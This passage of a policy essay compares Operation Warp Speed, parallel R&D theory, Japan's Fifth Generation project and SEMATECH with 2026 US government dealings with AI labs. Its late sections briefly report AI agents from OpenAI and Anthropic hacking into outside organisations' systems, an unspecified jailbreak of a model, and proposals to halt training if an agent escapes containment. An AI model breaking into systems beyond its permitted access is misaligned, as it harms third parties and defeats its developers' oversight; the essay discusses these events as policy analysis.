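Taking on Moderna's risk was no bargain for the government, although Moderna's doses look much cheaper than Pfizer's. Adding the $3 bonus and spreading the $430 million over the first 100 million doses brings the price to $19.55 per dose, almost exactly what Pfizer charged. In July the government had also promised Moderna up to $472 million more for its large trial, which would raise the figure to about $24. Later orders spread these costs over more doses.

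In return, the government got a second supplier that might otherwise have run short of cash, and a much better view of the work. The five companies that took development money let officials into their factories, but Pfizer did not. Each of the five also agreed that if it chose to stop making its vaccine or went bankrupt, it would license the formula and know-how so that another manufacturer could supply the government. This clause didn't cover production problems or price rises. Defense officials told GAO they were relying on competition between several vaccines, which would have been impossible with a single supplier, to prevent price gouging.

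### Nelson's argument for parallel paths

Officials funded several candidates at once. This costs more at first, but it can cost less in the end than backing the most promising candidate and turning to another only if it fails. The economist Richard Nelson explained why in 1961, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design is best.

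Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can pay for several prototypes at once, but it finishes only one aircraft and picks a good design if it has one. The last column adds $1 million for each month the air force waits.

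| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| 6 | 95% | $112.3 million | 41.4 months | $153.7 million |

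For the air force, building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves it from finishing a poor design. Three are best once delay is assigned a cost, and six would be best if that cost were $10 million a month. Warp Speed had good reason to value time very highly, because the pandemic was killing thousands of Americans a week.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. An air force that built up to three prototypes in turn, and stopped at the first good one, would expect to spend $80.4 million and wait 65.7 months. Building three at once would cost about $10 million more and save about 19 months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of having the result sooner, so the argument supports parallel work on urgent problems and is much weaker for minor ones.

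### Why six paths may be worth only three

The percentages in the table come from a simple formula. If each path succeeds with probability p, and the paths fail independently, the chance that at least one of n paths succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.4, one path succeeds 40% of the time, three succeed 78% of the time and six succeed 95% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw that makes every path fail, and that each path otherwise has a 50% chance of success. A single path then has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 79%, or 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁶). That is about the same as for three independent paths with a 40% chance each, and adding more paths could never raise it above 80%.

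Spreading the same six paths over three platforms removes most of this loss. If each platform carries two paths and has an independent 20% chance of a fatal flaw, each pair has a 60% chance of producing at least one success, and the three pairs together have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³).

Vaccines built on the same platform tended to succeed or fail together. Both mRNA vaccines worked and arrived quickly. Doctors linked both viral-vector vaccines to a rare clotting disorder, and both protein vaccines came too late for the first vaccination campaign. Six cases can't prove much, but they fit Warp Speed's reasons for mixing platforms. The two viral-vector vaccines also shared a manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, whose Baltimore factory mixed up their ingredients in early 2021 and spoiled about 15 million Janssen doses. All six vaccines targeted the spike protein. That target worked, but if it hadn't,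 mixing platforms would not have helped.

Scherer warns that paths are more likely to resemble each other when one organisation chooses them all, because it may favour certain broad approaches. This is a concern for a single national AI project with several internal teams. But separate companies aren't necessarily independent. Today's AI models share mistakes, which suggests that five labs amount to fewer than five independent attempts.

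### Calls for an AI version

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed an AI version in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Its goal would be an AI researcher that could fit ten years of progress in the field into one. The government would define the goal and the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, coordinate computing power, and protect the labs from foreign spies. Laye was certain that this would succeed within a year. Washington didn't adopt his plan, so his prediction is untested. The plan leaves out a promise to buy the result and a regulator that could reject it, both of which helped make Warp Speed work.

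Operation Warp Speed's clear deliverables and reliable tests would be hard to copy in frontier AI. A vaccine contract could state exactly what the company had to deliver, and a randomised trial could show whether it had done so. Frontier AI has no comparable endpoint, since researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence and each new model becomes the starting point for the next. The tests are also weaker, because developers can tune a model to a public benchmark.

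Even vaccine trials with tens of thousands of people were far too small to detect a rare clotting disorder linked to Janssen's vaccine. American regulators paused the vaccine after six reported cases among nearly seven million doses. They found the problem because doctors kept reporting cases after release, and they could stop further injections at once. A dangerous fault in an AI model might be just as rare, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

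Private demand is the largest difference. In 2020 a government order could determine whether a vaccine factory was worth building for a company. In 2026, Warp Speed's entire $29.2 billion in purchase orders would have covered only about seven months of OpenAI's planned compute spending. A promise to buy a more capable general-purpose model would mostly pay labs for work they were already doing. To the extent that it made winning more valuable, it would also give them another reason to cut corners on safety.

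Nelson's (1959) argument in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* doesn't justify the idea. It recommends parallel paths where the advance is large, the best route is uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only for individual experiments, because OpenAI's experiments together cost far more than its final training runs. The air force in Nelson's example also stops the losing designs before the expensive stage, whereas every AI lab goes on to train its own full-sized model. Warp Speed took several candidates through the expensive stage too, but only because people were dying while they waited for a vaccine.

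The one good argument for buying capability is that private demand could collapse, as Schneier and Sanders imagine when they propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. In that case, government orders spread across several labs could keep them in business as separate organisations, and the government could demand access and safety work in return. It would need to set an end date, or the rescue could become a permanent subsidy.

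### What a purchase commitment could buy

Purchase commitments suit products that would help many people but have few paying customers. Donors used such a commitment to speed up the supply of pneumococcal vaccines for young children in poorer countries. In AI, the closest equivalents are security, defences against attacks, and some kinds of safety research. A lab bears only part of the damage if someone steals its model or the model harms other people, so it has too little reason to pay for prevention.

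Security is probably the easiest of these to write into a contract. A government could promise to buy a set number of secure servers from any supplier whose design kept a model's weights safe from a team of professional hackers for, say, six months. The hackers would work for the government and earn a bonus for breaking in. A design that passed might still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service, but the result would be clearer than those of most AI tests.

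For software defences, the government could pay companies a fixed price for each serious vulnerability they found and repaired in widely used free software. It would pay only after the software's maintainers had accepted the repair. Project Glasswing suggests that AI could already supply such repairs in large numbers. The price would have to rise with the severity of the flaw, or companies would concentrate on the easy ones. Volunteer maintainers would also need money to check the repairs.

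Safety research is harder to buy this way because nobody can describe the finished product. An independent body could plant hidden harmful behaviour in test models and reward any method that found it. But a method might become very good at finding planted faults and still miss the ones that arise in ordinary training. Like Moderna, small research groups also can't wait years for payment. Grants and access to computing power would suit most of this work better.

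Samuel Hammond made an early case for such support in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He pointed out that few outside researchers had unrestricted access to large models and companies weren't eager to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that were easier to understand but performed worse. That remains a good reason for public funding. He also wanted the government to use its own secure data centres to train models far more powerful than companies could then justify, which would make it a builder of AI systems. In 2023, when the upper estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million, he thought several billion dollars would be enough for this, but by 2026 that sum would no longer put a government ahead of the labs.

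Whatever the government buys, the officials who want the programme to succeed shouldn't judge the product. Warp Speed could leave that judgment to the FDA, which already had the legal power to keep a vaccine off the market. CAISI, the nearest American equivalent for AI, tests models only with their makers' agreement. A purchase contract could require testing, but only for companies that wanted the contract. Pfizer could do without development money and keep federal officials out of its factories, and the leading AI labs need a government customer even less than Pfizer did.

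## Japan's Fifth Generation project and SEMATECH

In the 1980s, the Japanese and American governments each paid rival technology companies to work together, whereas Operation Warp Speed paid rival companies to work separately. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, chose its technical method at the start and kept to it throughout. SEMATECH, a consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987, changed its plans several times in its first few years and kept operating after its public funding ended.

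### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had reason to believe in joint research, because people in both Japan and the United States thought the chip technology projects it sponsored in the late 1970s had greatly improved Japanese companies' skills (Flamm and Wang, *SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003). MITI now wanted Japan to lead the world in computing, and it planned machines that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and talk in ordinary language. The plan alarmed other governments. In 1983 Britain started its Alvey programme and the US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative, both partly in response.

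MITI ran the project through ICOT, a central research institute in Tokyo. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other manufacturers lent it engineers for a few years at a time and built much of its hardware. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the staff at around 100 young engineers and the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), which averages only about $42 million a year.

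ICOT based its work on logic programming. The programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them, rather than carrying out steps the programmer has listed, as in an ordinary program. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Ann is Carol's grandmother. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the aim as combining this approach with parallel processing, in which many processors work on parts of a problem at the same time.

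Choosing the kind of language early let the teams that designed processors, an operating system and applications all start at once, because each knew what the others would use. But a mistake in that choice would affect all of them.

ICOT first built a personal workstation for logic programs and then a series of parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. It also produced a parallel logic language, KL1, and an operating system. A theorem-proving program on one of the machines settled several open questions in algebra, so the technology worked. Five manufacturers each built a different version of the parallel machine, but all five versions ran KL1, so they would all fail if customers didn't want logic programming.

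The specialised hardware became outdated quickly. From the mid-1980s, the speed of ordinary microprocessors rose by about half every year. At that rate, a special processor that started three times as fast would lose its lead in less than three years. Ordinary chips also sold in far larger numbers, which kept them cheap. By the early 1990s, a standard workstation could run logic programs well enough that few customers had a reason to buy anything else. MITI gave the project's software away in 1992 and then paid for a version of KL1 that ran on ordinary Unix computers.

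The project also did little with neural networks, which learn from examples and underlie today's frontier models. Few experts would have recommended them in 1982, so omitting them at the start was reasonable. But interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when the project was less than halfway through, and they were hard to fit into a plan built around logic. MITI's next large computing project, which started in 1992, did include them.

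### Judging the Fifth Generation project

Researchers who evaluated the project at its end viewed it more favorably than its commercial results would suggest. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as one efficient framework for designing both machines and software, and for its enormous gains from parallel processing. Tick (1992), an American, wrote *ICOT Evaluation Report* after spending a year at the institute on a US government grant, which shows how open the project was to foreigners. Both men worked on logic-based computing, so they could judge the machines expertly but were less well placed to say whether MITI should have spent the money on something else. Some supporters admitted they had hoped the project would have more influence abroad and prove beyond doubt that logic programming was superior.

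Defenders of the project also point to the people it trained. About 100 young engineers learned to design and program machines with hundreds of processors when few people anywhere had done so. Most went back to their companies, and parallel computing later became standard. This is a fair defence, and the project was inexpensive at $42 million a year, but nobody can know what the same engineers would have achieved on other work.

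The mistake did Japan little damage because the project never took over the industry. The manufacturers kept most of their engineers and went on selling mainframes and personal computers. If a national AI project took over every lab, the country would have no such businesses outside it to fall back on.

### How SEMATECH shared costs

American chip makers were losing sales to Japan, and in 1987 the Defense Science Board warned that their decline might threaten national security. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to improve how American factories made chips. Congress authorised the Defense Department to help pay for it. According to GAO (1992), officials expected the government to contribute $100 million a year for five years, matching what the members paid. The total of about $200 million a year was nearly five times ICOT's average budget.

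SEMATECH charged each member 1% of its semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996). A company with $3 billion in sales therefore paid 0.5%, while one with $50 million would have paid 2%. Smaller companies complained about the fee and about having to send some of their best engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas. Members lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff there, for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies and turned down a Japanese firm's American operation in 1988.

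The companies needed legal protection as well as money. Before the 1980s, rivals that did research together risked an antitrust case and damages of three times the harm they had caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture, and it limited damages to the actual harm if the venture had registered with the government. SEMATECH's own rules barred it from designing or selling chips, and it did not limit members' independent research. A joint AI safety laboratory could probably work within similar limits, but an agreement to delay new models would raise the antitrust problem that AI labs already face.

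### From shared factories to shared suppliers

SEMATECH began by buying equipment, testing it on its own production lines in Austin and sharing what it learned with members. One early aim was to cut the width of the lines on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), so that more circuits would fit. But companies that compete on how well they run their factories have good reason not to teach each other. They share much more interest in improving the machines, because they buy them from the same suppliers and all gain if they get better.

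Irwin and Klenow report that SEMATECH's projects with equipment makers received about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members any equipment that SEMATECH had helped develop. SEMATECH dropped that rule in late 1991 after equipment makers and non-members complained, but members kept the right to buy first.

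Suppliers and chip makers could also agree on how their machines should connect. A later review, *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, lists equipment interface standards among SEMATECH's results. A common interface lets a factory combine machines from several suppliers, and each chip maker can still choose its own products and production methods. ICOT had agreed on the central method, which left its members much less room to try others.

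LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that under its new direction, the consortium had given up on developing advanced production processes and was handing cash to equipment companies. Any member could leave with two years' notice, so the consortium could change direction without every company's agreement.

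### Did SEMATECH reduce duplication?

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how SEMATECH affected its members' research spending. They used 689 yearly observations from the accounts of 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993, including 6 of the 14 original members. They estimated whether companies spent a smaller share of their sales on research while they belonged to SEMATECH, controlling for each company's usual spending, its spending the year before, its age, and events that affected the whole industry in a given year.

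They estimated that membership reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that members in the sample would have spent 12% of their sales on research in 1991 without SEMATECH, compared with the 10.6% they did spend. The difference was about $300 million, or 9% of research spending by all the companies in the sample. (Members' average share actually rose after SEMATECH began, from 10.5% to 11.4%, but the share among non-members rose from 7.4% to 11.3%.)

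SEMATECH could have increased research spending by getting companies to pay for useful work that each would otherwise have left to its rivals, or reduced it by letting them share work they had been duplicating. Irwin and Klenow thought the fall in spending fitted the second explanation. They added that companies should be willing to pay for such savings themselves, so reducing duplication doesn't justify a subsidy.

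Flamm and Wang found serious problems with this study. They could not reproduce many of its results, even with data and code from its authors. Twelve of the 71 companies had no direct part in making semiconductors. The published table also swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. When Flamm and Wang repeated the main calculation, giving larger companies more weight showed a fall of about 1.5 points, but weighting all companies equally showed almost none. The estimates remained very uncertain after they added more companies and five more years of data. They still thought the evidence suggested that SEMATECH had reduced members' spending somewhat.

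They also rejected the conclusion about subsidies. Suppose two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before developing different products. If they share the cost of those projects, both products may become worth developing, and total research spending may rise even though the companies have stopped duplicating work. The public might also gain more from the research than the companies could earn from it, which can justify a subsidy whether or not the companies were duplicating each other's work.

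Even if the original estimate is right, it suggests modest savings for AI. A 9% cut in the five leading AI labs' spending on research compute in 2025 would have saved a little under $3 billion, far below the $20 billion ceiling for a merger. A full merger might save more than a consortium, because SEMATECH's members shared only part of their work, but it would also end the kind of separate research those members kept.

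Members thought SEMATECH was worth paying for. Its board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money, which ended in 1996, and companies then contributed more than they had before. By 1999 it had become an international consortium. The companies' continued funding is better evidence of SEMATECH's value to them than the disputed spending estimates, but it doesn't show that they would have started it without public money.

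### The dispute over the industry's recovery

The consortium's own history, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, notes that American industry had regained world leadership in chip manufacturing by 1992. Irwin and Klenow were wary of giving SEMATECH much credit for this. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition. The market was also moving from memory chips, where Japanese companies were strong, towards microprocessors, where Intel was strong. Profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium had barely started work.

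Some evidence suggests that SEMATECH helped its members. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. Prices rose for members that both made chips and built computers or other systems with them, but hardly moved for companies that mainly sold chips. Non-members seemed to gain a little too. The consortium probably helped companies make better chips, but a weaker dollar and the success of microprocessors could account for most of the US chip industry's recovery.

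In *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO concluded that a consortium of government and industry could improve an industry's technical position, but was uncertain whether anyone could repeat the success elsewhere.

### How a group can agree on the wrong method

ICOT's planners agreed on a method before they had much evidence about it. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) uses an example to show how a group that looks at evidence can also agree too soon. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, are choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses the treatment they think is better. At first, A and B think the old treatment is better, so only C and D test the new one.

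The new treatment is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it. Researchers would see each result 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse. The table shows how likely each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better. The last column uses the same assumptions, except that nobody shares results.

| Researcher | Before the tests | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
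|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the researchers share their results, all four fall below 50% and go back to the old treatment. They will never discover their mistake, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one. If they don't share, D stays above 50% and runs another test, which may correct the error. The chance of two misleading results is 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so this is fairly common.

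Zollman then simulated larger groups on a computer. The scientists all know that the old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds very slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is better or worse. Each scientist starts with a random opinion, uses the method that seems better, and updates that opinion using their own results and those of the scientists they are connected to. In one arrangement the scientists form a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, while in another everyone hears from everyone.

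The fully connected groups agreed much faster, but they were more likely to abandon the better method. A run of unlucky results reached everyone at once, whereas in a ring it reached only a few people and the others kept testing. Zollman checked every possible network of up to six scientists and found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. A small gain in accuracy sometimes took much more time.

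In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) argues that a group needs people to keep working on different ideas for a while. They may do so because they hear less from each other or hold strong opinions, but if both are true, the group may never settle on the better idea.

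The Fifth Generation project made a different mistake from the scientists in the model. Those scientists can get stuck only with the old method, because anyone who uses the new one keeps learning how good it is. ICOT got stuck with the new method because its engineers were following a ten-year plan that committed them to it, even though they could see ordinary computers improving every year. That improvement is another difference, since the old method in the model never gets better. The Manhattan Project's decision to drop the centrifuge is a closer match to the model, since it ended large-scale American work that could have shown how good the method was.

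### When less communication helps

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of assumptions and found that limiting communication helped only on hard problems, with few researchers, little data per round and two methods that were almost equally good. Zollman had assumed that the two methods succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

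Larger groups also have less to gain from isolation, because they collect so much data that a few misleading results hardly matter. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few research managers would accept for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

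Rosenstock and colleagues also think it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. Groups can avoid giving up too early if some members are stubborn or keep exploring an unpopular method. They can also agree on how much evidence they need before they reject a theory. Both remedies let everyone see all the results. A government could follow this advice by publishing comparable tests of AI models and funding a few teams to continue with methods the leading labs have dropped. This would give Nelson's parallel paths enough time to produce useful evidence.

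Frontier AI seems to fall inside the narrow range for some decisions and outside it for others. Only a handful of labs can afford the largest training runs, and each run is a single, very expensive test. Labs can quickly collect plenty of data from small experiments, and sharing more of it would probably help. The simulations can't show how closely real labs fit either description, and Rosenstock and colleagues warn that their models match real research only loosely.

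*When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, by the psychologist Tom Stafford, describes an experiment in which small groups of people tried to find the shortest route on a map. People who constantly saw each other's answers explored too few possibilities. The best arrangement was a compromise in which they saw the others' answers only every third round, which gave them time to work alone but still let them copy a good solution. AI labs do something vaguely similar when they work in private between releases.

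Lasting disagreement also has drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that what keeps a community diverse can also stop it from quickly adopting a theory that works. If half of doctors keep using the worse treatment after the evidence is clear, their patients get worse care.

### Agreeing on a method and agreeing on a safety rule

When labs search for a technical method, one success may be enough for everyone, as it was with vaccines, so adding labs improves the search. But every lab has to follow a precaution against a very dangerous model, because a single lab that ignores it can harm everybody. Adding labs makes it less likely that they all will. If five labs each independently have a 95% chance of following the precaution, the chance that they all do is 77%.

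Early agreement on a safety rule can therefore be worthwhile even when early agreement on a method is not. For example, labs could agree to stop a training run if an agent escapes its isolated environment, and to warn each other within a day. They might sometimes stop a run unnecessarily, but they could resume it after investigating, whereas they could not undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

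The difference is less clear when the safety rule requires a particular technical method, such as one kind of monitoring software, because every lab would then share that method's flaws. Safety research also shares some features with Zollman's hard problems, including few teams and little data on rare failures. It makes more sense for labs to agree on what should trigger a halt and how much evidence they need before they resume, while they keep testing different ways to contain their models. SEMATECH's members similarly standardised the connections between machines but kept their own ways of making chips.

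Even a good safety rule can become outdated, so labs could agree to one that expires after a year unless they renew it. That would give them a regular chance to change course, which ICOT's ten-year plan did not. It would also make it easier for a lab that disliked the rule to leave at renewal, so a government that wanted the rule to last might have to make it law.

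## The United States and the leading AI companies in 2026

Congress passed no law of that kind in 2026. The Trump administration left training to companies and tried to steer frontier AI through testing agreements, an executive order, a one-page accord and a task force. Companies could legally refuse any of these, but the government also took two mandatory measures, both against Anthropic.

### Testing by agreement

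According to The Cairo Review, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models give the government safety-test results and information about large compute clusters. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

After that, the government depended on agreements with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. These agreements let the institute's scientists test major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department published a page about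 the new agreements but soon took it down. In the Cairo Review's interpretation, the removal shows how sensitive the subject had become inside the administration.

CAISI can run the same tests on unreleased models from rival companies, which no lab can do for itself. This is a step towards the shared standards Polanyi thought independent researchers need. But each company decides what to hand over and when, and CAISI cannot make it fix a fault or delay a release. Labs probably show the government more if it keeps the results private, but their rivals then learn nothing from the tests.

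### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By early 2026 the US military was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, under terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit every lawful use, arguing that the law already limits what the armed forces may do and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic answered that its models were too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can infer from personal data the government can buy.

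In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would either use the Defense Production Act to force the change or declare the company a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei refused, and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon went ahead with the designation, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Congress wrote such powers mainly to keep hostile foreign suppliers out of sensitive systems.

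Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Tom's Hardware reported that the litigation was still unresolved in early June.

By then the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If so, the Pentagon was relying on a supplier it had labelled a risk.

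OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the February deadline, and Sam Altman said it included similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had a replacement almost immediately because the country had several labs, which makes the designation hard to justify. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can let the contract end and buy elsewhere, but the designation also threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies that work for the Pentagon. The argument about vetoes would be much stronger if only one lab could do the work, and it would then be a reason for the state to build its own model.

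### Thirty days of early access

Mythos also pushed the White House towards testing models before release. Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring on a planned order, and that an early draft would have made testing mandatory. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model; Geo News reports that companies wanted 14. In May David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow American companies in their race with China. White House staff had believed Sacks supported it. Trump backed away from the order, but on 2 June he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

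Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains how the order was meant to work. A developer can submit a model to the government, which runs classified tests of its hacking ability. If the model scores above a threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme.

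*Trump issues executive order for 30-day voluntary review of advanced AI* (Gungor, 2026) quotes a clause stating that the order should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance before publication. Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block a dangerous release.

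The companies fought over the number of days because, as Dean Ball points out, a lab has only a few months to earn back much of a model's cost. A 90-day wait would have been longer than the median lead on Epoch AI's index, while 30 days would use up about three-fifths of it. The actual delay could be much shorter, because officials can test a model while its developer finishes its own checks. It would approach the full 30 days only if the lab had nothing else left to do before release.

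Keeping the tests classified stops developers from training a model to do well on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold makes sense or whether the NSA applies it evenly. The NSA has another interest in the result, because it attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones and may want to use a model that would be dangerous in public hands.

The order also lets officials help choose which trusted partners get a model early, but Mondaq notes that it gives no criteria for the choice. Early access gives a partner a head start on attackers. Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use this power against companies it was in conflict with, which is a reasonable worry after the Pentagon's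 treatment of Anthropic.

A less controversial part of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, with other agencies, is to coordinate companies and operators of critical infrastructure as they scan for flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Without that coordination, two hospitals that use the same software might both pay to find the same bug, while a small bank might never look. A government can reduce this duplication without owning a model, and doing so leaves the labs free to pursue different methods.

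### The restriction on Fable 5

Within weeks of signing an order that ruled out licensing, the government restricted access to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had prepared for the public. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards, but had offered no evidence or details. Amazon Web Services, which hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted the government. Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

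Tsiphorah Fried describes the measure as export controls, which hints at its legal basis. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign citizens inside the United States. A company that sells a model over the internet can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign, so an export rule could force it to cut off Americans too. Congress also exempted decisions under that law from most ordinary court review. If the restriction rested on this law, Anthropic could have asked the department to reconsider but would have struggled to get a judge to review the evidence.

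The government may have had a good reason to act quickly. If the jailbreak gave anyone with an account the hacking ability of Mythos 5, attackers would have learned what to look for from a public hearing. American regulators also acted on little evidence when they paused Janssen's vaccine, but they published the number of cases and the reason for the pause. Doctors outside the government could then judge whether the pause made sense, while nobody outside could judge the decision on Fable 5.

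The Cairo Review expects cloud companies to become something close to regulators, because they can see how customers use the models they host. Amazon is an awkward fit for that role because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sells its own models. A restriction could therefore help or hurt it in several ways at once.

The episode also affected other companies. Several AI executives reportedly now think the government expects early access to their models and regular consultation before big launches, even though the June order describes participation as voluntary. A lab that has just seen officials restrict a competitor's product has a strong reason to comply. The government gets more cooperation this way, but companies don't get the published rules and right of appeal that would normally come with a legal duty. The Cairo Review adds that each discretionary intervention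 makes open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who worry that Washington might cut off their supplier.

### The September accord, clause by clause

The summer's break-ins by AI agents led to another voluntary measure. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes in full. Trump also ordered agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

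The lowest layer is internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. The companies had to promise monitoring because they could not yet guarantee safe behaviour. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both failed to keep their agents out of other organisations' systems.

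An internal team must then check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults, which depends on managers listening to the team. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

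An outside auditor or evaluator must independently assess the same controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the text sets no common testing method. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and a pass at one lab may not mean the same as a pass at another. Different auditors might notice different faults, which would be useful if they shared their findings.

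An independent committee of the board sits above all of these, receives the reports and oversees repairs. Its members have legal duties to the company and its shareholders. They would have more reason to prevent an expensive scandal than to spend money on a danger that mostly threatens people outside the company.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop safety standards. Because the accord is not a statute, it can't remove the antitrust risk of agreeing to delay new models. None of its four clauses limits the pace of development, an issue Amodei had raised earlier that month. That omission is part of the reason six rivals could agree on the one-page text.

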